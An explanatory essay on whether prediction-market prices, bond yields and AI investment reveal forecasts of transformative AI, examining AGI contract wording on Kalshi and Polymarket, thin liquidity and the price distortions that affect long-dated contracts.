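# Prediction markets and investor behaviour as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive

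## How can a market price carry a forecast?

Some economists and forecasters treat prices in prediction markets and financial markets as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a change would affect wages, company profits, economic growth and perhaps human survival, so people with money at stake have a reason to anticipate it. If they expect it, the prices they pay for bonds, shares and bets should shift. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made a version of this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. They observed that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or investors were badly wrong about it.

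Choosing between those two readings requires knowing how much of investors' belief a price reveals and which event that belief is about.

### Transformative AI and AGI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added more specific criteria. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it performed, at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or over half of world wages in 2016, or if an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons drove the transition itself.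 A system could meet one of these criteria and still lack many human abilities.

Transformative AI has never had a precise definition. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from clear what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Economists need a number to calculate with, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, call AI transformative if it causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, or if it causes human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use a much weaker definition, which requires only a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. Evidence that investors expect AI to meet the weaker definition is weak evidence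 that they expect it to meet the stricter one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most mental work. The term is defined by what a system can do, regardless of its economic effects, and the details vary a good deal between definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten domains worth 10% each and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with both models at zero for storing new long-term memories. It also warns that the score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task" humans can, a definition that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects and criticises.

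These differences change whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim met definitions based on task performance but not those in three other families. It could not be judged under a fifth family, based on economic effects, without data on whether AI was replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it. The problem has persisted as systems have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

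A bet on AGI could pay out in a year of ordinary economic growth, and a bond trader who had ignored AI would have made no mistake.

### Contracts, asset prices and capital

The most direct market evidence comes from event contracts traded on prediction markets. Each contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. The contract names its event, so nobody has to guess what the price refers to, but the price's meaning still depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether the contract pays.

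Asset prices are a less direct source of forecasts about AI. Governments don't issue 30-year bonds with AI in mind, and the price of such a bond moves for many reasons, but its buyer has to form some view of the next 30 years. Inferring what investors expect from AI requires an economic theory of how AI would affect the bond's price.

Quantities of capital are a different sort of evidence from prices, because they show how much people commit but not at what odds. They include capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and investor positioning, which is what investors hold, borrow or bet against. Andrews and Farboodi cite a study by Wachter and Wachter (2026) that uses a model of the economy and the industry's own forecasts to infer beliefs from AI spending by the large US technology firms. It infers that these firms expect high GDP growth,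 with wide uncertainty around it.

Metaculus, which comes up often in this debate, is a forecasting platform rather than a market. Its users state probabilities and dates but do not buy or sell anything. Andrews and Farboodi use its median forecast for general AI to classify AI model releases as good or bad news about the pace of progress. Such a forecast needs no correction for what money will be worth when the event happens, but someone who thinks the median is foolish cannot make money by moving it.

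*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) provides a small piece of evidence on how much that matters. It uses data from Probability Football, a free contest in which players gave a probability for every game of the American football season. A player who gave a team 80% scored 84 points if it won and lost 156 if it did not, under a formula that gave players the best expected score for reporting their true beliefs. Two mock entrants in 2003 copied the prices from two betting markets, one using real money and the other play money. They finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. Market prices beat nearly every individual forecaster, but this doesn't show that they would beat a median of forecasters, which is what Metaculus publishes. Football games also resolve within days, unlike questions about when transformative AI will arrive.

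### How trading gathers information

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 40 cents, and an engineer learns something that leads her to put the chance of the event at 60%. The contract is now worth 60 cents to her, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A lawyer who knows of an obstacle sells, which pushes the price down. Neither has to publish their reasons or know that the other exists. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a single price can in this way bring about the outcome that one person with all the traders' information would have reached.

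Experiments partly support him. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews laboratory work by Plott and Sunder (1988) in which traders with different, noisy signals arrived at prices that identified a fact none of them knew for certain. Maresca also cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on US elections. Across five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, prices there were closer to the result than the polls were in 74% of 964 comparisons. According to two studies Maresca cites, Forsythe and colleagues (1992) and Oliven and Rietz (2004), efficient pricing in these markets often depends on a small number of "marginal traders" who correct the biases of less active participants.

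The efficient market hypothesis generalises this, holding that prices already reflect the available information because anyone who knew better could profit by trading. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, describes a strong form in which the price is a sufficient statistic for the traders' private information, so that a person who knows the price would gain nothing from hearing what any of them knows. He adds that this is only a hypothesis, which may hold in some settings. Even an efficient price can turn out badly wrong if nobody had the relevant information. The mechanism also depends on informed traders having enough money and patience to keep trading until the mispricing is gone. Economists call the costs and risks that stop them limits to arbitrage. These limits are stronger when a contract pays only years from now, since the money could be earning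 a return elsewhere in the meantime.

### Why a price is not simply a probability

In his paper, Manski examined what justifies reading a price of 33 cents as a 33% chance. He found less justification than he had expected from the way people talked about prediction markets.

His model has traders who are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their expected winnings, and who each have a fixed budget unrelated to their beliefs. At a price of 33 cents, everyone who puts the chance above 33% spends their whole budget betting on the event, and everyone who puts it below 33% spends theirs betting against it, at 67 cents a contract. A dollar buys about three contracts for the event but only one and a half against it. Each contract on one side must be matched by one on the other, so the market balances only when twice as many traders bet against the event as bet on it. We can therefore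 infer from the price only that about a third of traders put the chance above 33%. In general, the price equals the share of traders who put the chance above that price.

The price only loosely constrains the average belief. If the price is π, the mean belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At 33 cents, this range runs from 11% to 55%. The low end occurs when two-thirds of traders are sure the event will not happen and the rest put its probability barely above 33%. The high end occurs when a third are sure it will happen and the rest put its probability barely below 33%. Manski notes that the range narrows in percentage points for prices near zero or one, but at 5 cents it still runs from 0.25% to almost 10%, and those are very different forecasts for an event as large as transformative AI.

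Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), an early response, argued that he had refuted something nobody believed. It said the case for prediction markets was that prices predict events well, perhaps better than anything else, and that a price can do this without equalling the traders' average belief. This is correct, but it relies on a track record, and there is little of one for events decades away.

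Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered the theoretical question directly, by changing the assumption about risk. Their traders have log utility: each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, which makes losing everything intolerable, so they never bet it all. A trader with wealth y who puts the chance at q buys

y × (q − π) / (π × (1 − π))

contracts, and a negative number means selling. The stake grows in proportion to the trader's wealth and to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales cancel at exactly one price, the wealth-weighted average of beliefs. If one trader has $300 and believes 10%, and another has $100 and believes 50%, the price is 20 cents, although the simple average of the two beliefs is 30%. Weighting by wealth may even help, if people who judge well tend to get richer. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, worked out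 a similar reply independently.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz then modelled traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs ranged over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, and they concluded that Manski had analysed a worst case. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts their mathematics and says that the price depends in general on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. The remaining dispute is over how far prices differ from average beliefs in practice. Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to be right about most contracts, but they say their result weakens when prices are near zero or one and when beliefs are widely dispersed, and contracts on transformative AI could easily meet both conditions.

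### When the event changes what money is worth

Their model also assumes that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the bet. That assumption is harmless for football, but transformative AI would affect nearly everyone's wealth, whether or not they had bet. If AI made people much richer, an extra dollar would matter less to them once it arrived, so they would pay less today for a contract that delivers a dollar then.

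Economists capture this with the discount factor (in full, the stochastic discount factor), which is what a dollar in a given future state is worth to investors today. Take an event with a 20% chance, and suppose a dollar is worth half as much if it happens. The promise of a dollar if it happens is worth 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the promise of a dollar if it does not is worth 0.80. Someone who holds both promises gets a dollar for certain, so, ignoring delay, the two prices must add up to one dollar. The price of the first is therefore

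0.20 × 0.5 / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80) = 0.11,

or 11 cents. Every trader in this example agrees that the chance is 20%, and a reader who takes the price for a probability gets little more than half of that. The error can go the other way. Were the event to leave traders poorer, so that a dollar was worth twice as much to them, the same 20% would sell for 33 cents.

In the extreme case, the price carries no forecast. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the discount factor could be zero after human extinction, when no one is left to spend money, or in a world so abundant that nobody needs it. A contract that pays only in such a world is worth nothing today, however likely that world is. Comparing its price with that of another asset that pays on the same date does not help, because the ratio depends only on beliefs about futures in which money still has value.

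This difficulty is smaller for bonds. The price of a bond that pays one dollar in 30 years is the average discount factor over all the futures investors can imagine, including those in which a dollar is worthless, so a higher chance of such a future lowers the price. Investors usually quote the yield, the annual return from holding the bond to its end, which rises when the price falls. A 30-year bond that costs 55 cents yields about 2% a year, and one that costs 41 cents yields about 3%. Market commentary gives changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. Savers care about the real interest rate, which is the rate minus expected inflation. The cleanest measure of it in the United States comes from TIPS, government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Chow and colleagues argue that expectations of either very fast growth or extinction would raise real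 rates. Share prices are harder to interpret because they depend on both the discount factor and expected profits.

### What makes a price evidence

A price can be informative without being a probability, as long as it would have been different if the world were different. The likelihood ratio measures how informative it is, and is the probability of seeing that price under one hypothesis divided by the probability of seeing it under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

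Here is how this works for low real interest rates, with made-up numbers. Someone gives transformative AI within 30 years a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. She thinks rates this low would occur 60% of the time if it were not coming and 20% of the time if it were, since investors might fail to notice. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 9 and her forecast drops to 10%. If she decides instead that investors don't take AI into account at all, low rates are equally probable either way, the ratio is one, and she should stay at 25%. Chow and colleagues offered two readings of low rates, that timelines are long or that the market is wrong. She can use the evidence without choosing between them, because the ratio can reflect the weight she gives to each.

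Contract prices, asset prices and levels of investment support a forecast only to the extent that they would have been different if the forecast were wrong. A low price for a contract that pays out if AGI arrives early is evidence against early AGI only to the extent that the price would have been higher had AGI been close. Similarly, record spending on data centres is evidence for transformative AI only to the extent that firms would have spent less if they had expected the technology to be merely useful.

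## What do current contracts on AGI measure?

The main real-money AGI contracts pay out when a company announces that it has built AGI. They don't require faster economic growth, job losses or any test of the system. Their prices are therefore forecasts of company announcements, and are evidence about transformative AI only to the extent that those announcements reflect progress in the technology.

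### How the contracts define the event

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has a contract on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing in a crypto wallet, the contract pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the stated date. The summary of the rules doesn't define AGI and names only OpenAI as a source for the outcome. A second Kalshi contract covers any company, public or private, and also requires an official announcement, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*.

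Polymarket, a rival exchange where people trade with cryptocurrency, has a contract on whether OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" will announce by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. According to the rules reproduced on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trading, the contract is settled primarily using official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used".

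Manifold's users bet play money and write the questions themselves, so the wording varies. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* required only a claim by OpenAI or a top executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* defined AGI by its ability to match or exceed humans across a wide range of tasks, but it would have resolved to yes on OpenAI's statement alone, whether or not GPT-5 met that definition. Other Manifold questions are about the arrival of AGI itself. *When Will We Reach AGI*, a column in The Information published before 2026, reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after.

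### Who decides whether a contract pays

On Polymarket, approved users propose a contract's outcome, which stands unless someone challenges it, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. Challenges go to a dispute system called UMA, where holders of its crypto token can vote on the outcome. ClearMarket grades contracts on how clearly they resolve, and it gives the OpenAI contract a C because the contract relies on several sources without a rule for choosing between them.

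Polymarket has already had trouble with that combination of sources. a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from a venture capital firm's crypto arm, describes contracts on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so official information conflicted with credible reporting. Another contract, on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit to an event, drew over $200 million in bets. It first resolved to "yes", then changed to "no" after UMA token holders disputed the result. According to the newsletter, when traders distrust the process, prices reflect both the event's probability and traders' guesses about the ruling.

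Kalshi avoids conflicts between sources by relying on OpenAI alone, but this lets OpenAI decide the outcome of a bet about itself. The two companies also have a business deal, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, reported in July was OpenAI's first with a prediction market. The deal concerns football odds, not AGI, but Kalshi would be in an awkward position if it had to rule on an ambiguous statement by its partner.

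The prices below come from different dates, so they are not a snapshot of a single day.

| Contract | Pays if | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces AGI | 3 April 2026: 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (Solflare) |
| Kalshi, any company | Any company officially announces AGI | 28 March 2026: 56% before 2029, 57% before 2030, 62% before 2031 (PredictMarketCap) |
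| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or its representative announces AGI | Early June 2026: 12% before 2027 (ClearMarket) |
| Manifold (play money) | AGI arrives | Before the start of 2026: about 50% before 2036 (The Information) |

### OpenAI's reasons to announce AGI

An announcement would bring OpenAI attention, and perhaps customers and investors. It could also bring ridicule, or closer scrutiny from governments. For some years, OpenAI's legal agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, also attached financial consequences to AGI. In the comments on Manifold's 2025 question, one user thought an announcement was years away, because OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI for the question to resolve to "yes".

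Miller (2026) reported in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* that the AGI agreement ended in April 2026. According to Polymarket's commentary on its contract, the new deal removed payment terms that AGI would have triggered, which was a sign that no breakthrough was imminent. That inference is weak. If a declaration of AGI no longer changes what one company owes the other, OpenAI can make one more easily, and its lawyers have less reason to object. The new deal could therefore have made an announcement more likely without AGI being any closer.

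The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much can depend on a contract's wording. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's president, Brockman, had described himself as "70 to 80% there" on the question of AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He proclaimed the "AGI era" when Astra came out. On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. TechSpot (2026) remarked that he sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

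Huang doesn't represent OpenAI, so his post could not settle a contract about what OpenAI announces. It also fits poorly with Kalshi's contract, which covers any company, because he was crediting another firm's model. Brockman does represent OpenAI, but declaring an "AGI era" is not clearly the same as announcing that the company has created AGI. Polymarket's contract seems to have stayed open after both remarks. On 7 September, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still referred to what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027.

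Remarks can move a contract's price even when they cannot settle it. Polymarket's commentary, written before Astra's launch, attributes a brief spike in the odds to Huang's "bold rhetoric". He had told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI already existed, but his definition required only that an AI agent create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

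If Brockman had phrased his remark a little differently, holders of "yes" contracts would have had a good claim to be paid, even though many economists and researchers would have disagreed that AGI existed. One of them is Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 argument about interest rates. "We just absolutely have not achieved AGI", he told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, had recently moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify at his request, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

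### From an announcement to AGI itself

We can infer the chance of AGI from the chance of an announcement only if we know how likely OpenAI is to announce AGI when it has built it and when it hasn't. Suppose the price of an announcement before 2030 is 45%, and that we can treat this price as a probability. Suppose also that OpenAI would announce AGI 90% of the time if it had built it and 30% of the time if it hadn't. The implied chance of AGI is then 25%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the chance of a premature announcement is 40% instead, the implied chance of AGI falls to 10%. Both cases are consistent with the same price, so we can't determine the chance of AGI from the price alone.

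Forecasts about the system itself avoid this problem, but they need a definition of that system. Metaculus has two well-known questions on AGI. The easier one is about a "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90% accuracy, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound, use a robot to assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. Both also require someone to announce the system publicly.

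In late July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed a community forecast of August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the harder one. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports a Metaculus median close to the later date from early in the year, with a 25% chance by 2029. Kalshi's 44% for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 thus falls between Metaculus's probabilities for the two versions, since its forecasters consider the weak version more likely than not by then and the harder one less likely than not.

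Forecasts are much later under a stricter definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median respondent gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Halving the 80%, because the median date splits the probability in two, gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 for the expert forecast. This is only approximate, since medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, but it is close to the price that Kalshi's traders put on an announcement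 by 2030.

Some of this gap comes from differences in who is answering. The institute has suggested that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. But the definitions alone could produce a large gap, since a company could announce that it has built AGI even if its system fails at many professions.

### What the prices imply about timing

A contract with several deadlines also carries a forecast of when the event will happen. If we treat Kalshi's prices of 3 April as probabilities, the chance of an announcement in 2027, given none before then, is

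(26 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 13%.

The same calculation for 2028 and 2029 together gives (44 − 26) / (100 − 26) = 24%, or about 13% a year. The traders seemed to expect a steady yearly chance of an announcement.

By mid-June, Kalshi's AGI contracts were reportedly priced at 5% for before 2027, 29% for before 2028 and 45% for before 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived earlier, these prices imply a 25% chance in 2027, then about 12% a year in 2028 and 2029. That drop would be odd if traders were forecasting technical progress, because AI systems would be getting better over the same period.

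One possible explanation is that if a year passed without an announcement, traders would think OpenAI less likely to be willing to make one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is willing to announce AGI at all and, if it is, a 50% chance each year that it does. The chance of an announcement in the first year is then 25%. If that year passes without one, the chance that OpenAI is willing falls to one in three, and the chance of an announcement over the next two years is again 25%, or about 13% a year. These figures are close to the June prices, though the calculation includes no assumption about AI progress. Traders might also have had a particular event in 2027 in mind, such as a model release. Prices for later deadlines may also be distorted because traders have to tie up their money for longer.

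However, the drop may be noise. It was absent in April and appeared because the price for 2026 fell by ten points while the later prices rose slightly. The passage of time explains only some of that fall. At a constant monthly risk, a 15% chance in early April would have shrunk to about 11% by mid-June. Polymarket's nearly identical contract stood at 12% in early June, so Kalshi's 5% looks like the outlier. If we replace it with 12%, the implied chance in 2027 is 19% and about half the drop disappears.

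### How little money is behind them

In principle, traders should close a gap like that between 5% and 12%. If both prices were available at once, someone could buy "yes" on Kalshi for 5 cents and "no" on Polymarket for 88 cents. The pair would cost 93 cents and normally pay a dollar by the end of the year. That is a return of more than 7% in about six months, before fees.

The trade is risky because the trader could lose both bets. If an OpenAI executive made a loose claim that news outlets reported as an announcement of AGI, Polymarket might resolve to "yes" based on that reporting, while Kalshi resolved to "no" because OpenAI had not confirmed it. The possible profit is also small. Struct put the liquidity in Polymarket's contract, meaning the money in standing offers to trade, at $9,139 in June. Even someone who used all of it would have made well under $1,000.

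By then, 504 traders had bought and sold $78,000 worth of the contract, about $155 each, since it opened in October 2025. This volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it, so it differs from open interest, the amount still at stake. The market is small by either measure. On the same exchange, a question about whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of June had drawn $3.15 million. The contract on when Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, would list on the stock market had drawn $6 million by 28 October, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). That is nearly 80 times as much as the AGI contract had drawn by June.

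Play-money markets can be even easier to move. On Manifold's 2025 question about OpenAI, a single bet of 500 units of play money lowered the price from 23% to 15%.

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI shows that prices can be wrong when nobody has a good reason to correct them. On 28 March 2026 it put the chance of an announcement before April 2028 at 51% and before July 2028 at 48%. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because any announcement before April is also before July. A trader could in theory have bought "no" on April for 49 cents and "yes" on July for 48 cents, and been sure to get back at least a dollar. But the 3-cent gain on 97 cents might have taken more than two years to arrive, a return of less than 1.5% a year before fees, unless the exchange pays interest on the position. A sensible trader might well leave the error alone. The neighbouring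 prices are also erratic. They imply about a 2% chance of an announcement in 2029 and a 12% chance in 2030, a pattern that is hard to explain with any theory of AI progress.

*Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, gives a reason so little money goes into such questions. Many of the questions its author most wanted answered, including whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI, are distant, conditional or hard to resolve, and exchanges can do very well without them. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

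### What employees of AI companies can reveal

Some traders know much more than others. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in one week, so an employee who knew the release date could have made a lot of money.

Insider trading is unfair to whoever takes the other side, but it can help people who only want to read the price. Astral Codex Ten argues that it "should only increase accuracy". This is plausible for a model release, because the company sets the date and some of its staff know it, so their trades can reveal it days before the company announces it.

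The argument is much weaker for AGI. An OpenAI employee may know that the company plans to announce AGI next week, and buying on that knowledge would make the price a better forecast of the announcement. It would make the price a better forecast of AGI itself only if the announcement was accurate. Polymarket's contract also offers so little money that the trade would hardly be worth risking a job for.

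Executives can make an announcement as well as predict one. Markets have had trouble before when someone could change the source that settles a bet. a16z crypto describes a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the payout. An executive who holds "yes" contracts on AGI could influence the payout more easily, since a sentence in an interview might be enough to settle them.

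Even the best-placed OpenAI employee has little useful inside information about an AGI announcement in 2029. Staff can see unreleased models and internal research plans, which may justify a different forecast from the public's. But in 2026 nobody at the company knows which systems it will have three years later, or what its executives will call them.

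## Why are prices less reliable for distant events?

Even traders who know the right probability may leave a distant contract mispriced, because trading on it ties up their money until the contract pays out. The opportunity cost, meaning the return they could have earned elsewhere, is negligible for a football match on Saturday, but over ten years it can exceed the profit from correcting the price.

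### A ten-year contract on a 5% event

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a contract on it pays out in ten years. The traders are risk-neutral, can earn 5% a year elsewhere and get no interest on money they put into the market. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to $1.63 (1.05^10) in those ten years.

Someone who buys the contract at price p expects to get back 5 cents on average. Investing p elsewhere would give her 1.63p, so buying makes sense only if 1.63p is less than 5 cents, which means a price below 3 cents. Someone who bets against the event pays 1 − p and expects 95 cents. This makes sense only if 1.63 × (1 − p) is less than 95 cents, which means a price above 42 cents. With probability q, annual return r and T years to wait, the two limits are:

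buy only below q / (1 + r)^T

bet against only above 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

Nobody gains by opening a position when the price is between these limits. If the last trade was at 30 cents, the price can stay there even if everyone thinks the contract should be worth 5 cents.

| Years until payment | Buying pays below | Betting against pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| 5 | 4 cents | 26 cents |
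| 10 | 3 cents | 42 cents |
| 30 | 1 cent | 78 cents |

The gap between the limits is the same however likely the event is. One "yes" and one "no" contract together cost a dollar today and pay a dollar in ten years, which is worth only 61 cents now. The two buyers lose 39 cents between them, so traders who agree about the event have no reason to open new positions. But they would gladly close positions they already hold. A holder of "yes" and a holder of "no" can cancel their contracts against each other and split the dollar now, and any price between 3 and 42 cents leaves both better off. Even a recent trade at 30 cents may therefore be very weak evidence of what people believe.

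The same arithmetic gives the range of beliefs compatible with a price. A ten-year contract could stay at 40 cents if all traders shared the same estimate of the chance, anywhere between 2% and 65%. At 10 cents, the shared estimate could be anything up to 16%, so prices near zero rule out more than prices in the middle do. The problem is milder over shorter periods but still noticeable. Without interest, Kalshi's April price of 44 cents for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 could have persisted even if every trader had put the chance at 33%.

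Opportunity cost can deter even traders who plan to sell before the contract pays. Someone who bets against the event at 40 cents needs the price to fall, which could happen next month. But she depends on other traders to push it down, and they face the same opportunity cost. If the price falls only as fast as the upper limit forces it to, it will be 26 cents after five years. She will have made 14 cents on a stake of 60, or about 23%, when she could have earned 28% elsewhere.

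The example also assumes a return of only 5%. At 10%, which Maresca assumes for shares, the ten-year range widens to between 2 and 63 cents. Contracts on whether something happens *before* a date usually pay buyers as soon as the event occurs, while people who bet against it must wait for the deadline. This raises the highest price at which buying makes sense but doesn't change the lowest price at which betting against the event does.

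### Why prices drift towards 50 cents

If all traders had the same beliefs, the price could settle anywhere in the range. Real traders disagree, which tends to pull the price towards the middle.

Antweiler (2012) analysed this problem in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* because people wanted to use prediction markets for questions such as climate change, but most contracts lasted less than a year. In his model, opportunity cost keeps out traders whose expected gain is too small, which makes the market less liquid. Opportunity cost also keeps out more traders on one side than the other, because the two sides put up different amounts of money.

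If an event has a 20% chance and its price is 18 cents, a buyer expects to gain 2 cents on a stake of 18 cents, a return of 11%. If the price is 22 cents, someone betting against the event expects the same 2-cent gain on a stake of 78 cents, a return of less than 3%. When money can earn 5% elsewhere over the same period, traders will correct the price that is too low and ignore the one that is too high. For an event with an 80% chance, the price is more likely to stay too low. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to traders with different attitudes to risk who could also invest in shares. In that version, an event with a 5% chance that is two years away has a price of about 11 cents.

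Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reached a similar result by adding time to Manski's model, in which traders stake their whole budget on one side. Write b for (1 + r)^T, the amount to which a dollar would grow by the payment date. At price p, everyone whose belief lies between

1 − (1 − p)b and pb

stays out of the market. At a price of 20 cents and b = 1.2, which is a little under four years at 5%, this no-trade region runs from 4% to 24%. A trader who puts the chance at 5% thinks the contract costs four times what it should, and still doesn't bet against it.

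The region extends 16 points below the price and only 4 above it, but this doesn't prove that the price will rise. With $100, a seller can take on 125 contracts at 80 cents each, while a buyer can get 500 at 20 cents. If beliefs were evenly spread, four times as many sellers as buyers would leave, but each seller would take away a quarter as many contracts as each buyer, so the effects would cancel. Page and Clemen's result therefore needs another condition: when the price is below 50 cents, more traders must hold beliefs just below it than just above it. Any symmetric, single-peaked spread of beliefs meets this condition, because in Manski's model the price already lies between the median belief and 50%. More selling than buying then disappears, and the price rises. Page and Clemen also simulated markets of 10,000 traders, some with log utility, and found that prices moved towards 50 cents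 there too.

Longer delays distort prices more. If money invested elsewhere earns 5% a year, someone certain that an event will happen shouldn't pay more than 61 cents for a contract that pays $1 in ten years. Someone certain that it won't happen shouldn't bet against it when the price is below 39 cents. These two people would therefore trade with each other only at prices between 39 and 61 cents. If the payout is more than about 14 years away, which is how long money invested elsewhere takes to double, no price suits them both.

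Prices for distant events are least reliable when the event is unlikely. Adding six cents to a price of 5 cents more than doubles the implied probability, whereas adding six cents to a price of 40 cents raises it by only 15%. The prices of long-dated contracts will probably overstate a small chance of early transformative AI.

### What happened on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on data from Intrade, a prediction market exchange that has since closed. The data covered 1,787 markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007, with more than 500,000 transactions. About 60% of the markets were on sport and 17% on politics, and the rest were on subjects such as economic data and the Academy Awards. The markets lasted 205 days on average and 649 days at most.

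Intrade contracts that traded at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were therefore about 5 to 7 points too close to 50 overall, and 9 to 13 points too close in politics. This is a favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. The bias was stronger in contracts with more than 100 days to go. Maresca attributes a range of 4.7 to 10.9 points to these longer contracts, but that range seems to mix an error with a payout rate. The 4.7 is the error at 20 cents for Intrade contracts of every length, and the 10.9 matches the percentage of 20-cent political contracts that paid out.

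The delay in getting money back can explain these errors only if traders wanted returns well above bank interest. Betting against the average 20-cent contract cost 80 cents and returned 84.7 cents, a gain of 6%. Even if the money was tied up for the full 205 days, that is almost 11% a year. Buying contracts priced at 80 cents would have earned about 17% a year, and traders who entered later would have waited less.

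Page and Clemen tested a simple rule on the second half of their data, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below. It earned 9.55% on average, and only a discount rate of 25% would have cancelled the gain. They suggest that good traders may have alternatives this attractive, since five trades that each make 2% earn over 10% in total. Some people may also dislike having money stuck where they can't gamble with it. Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias remained.

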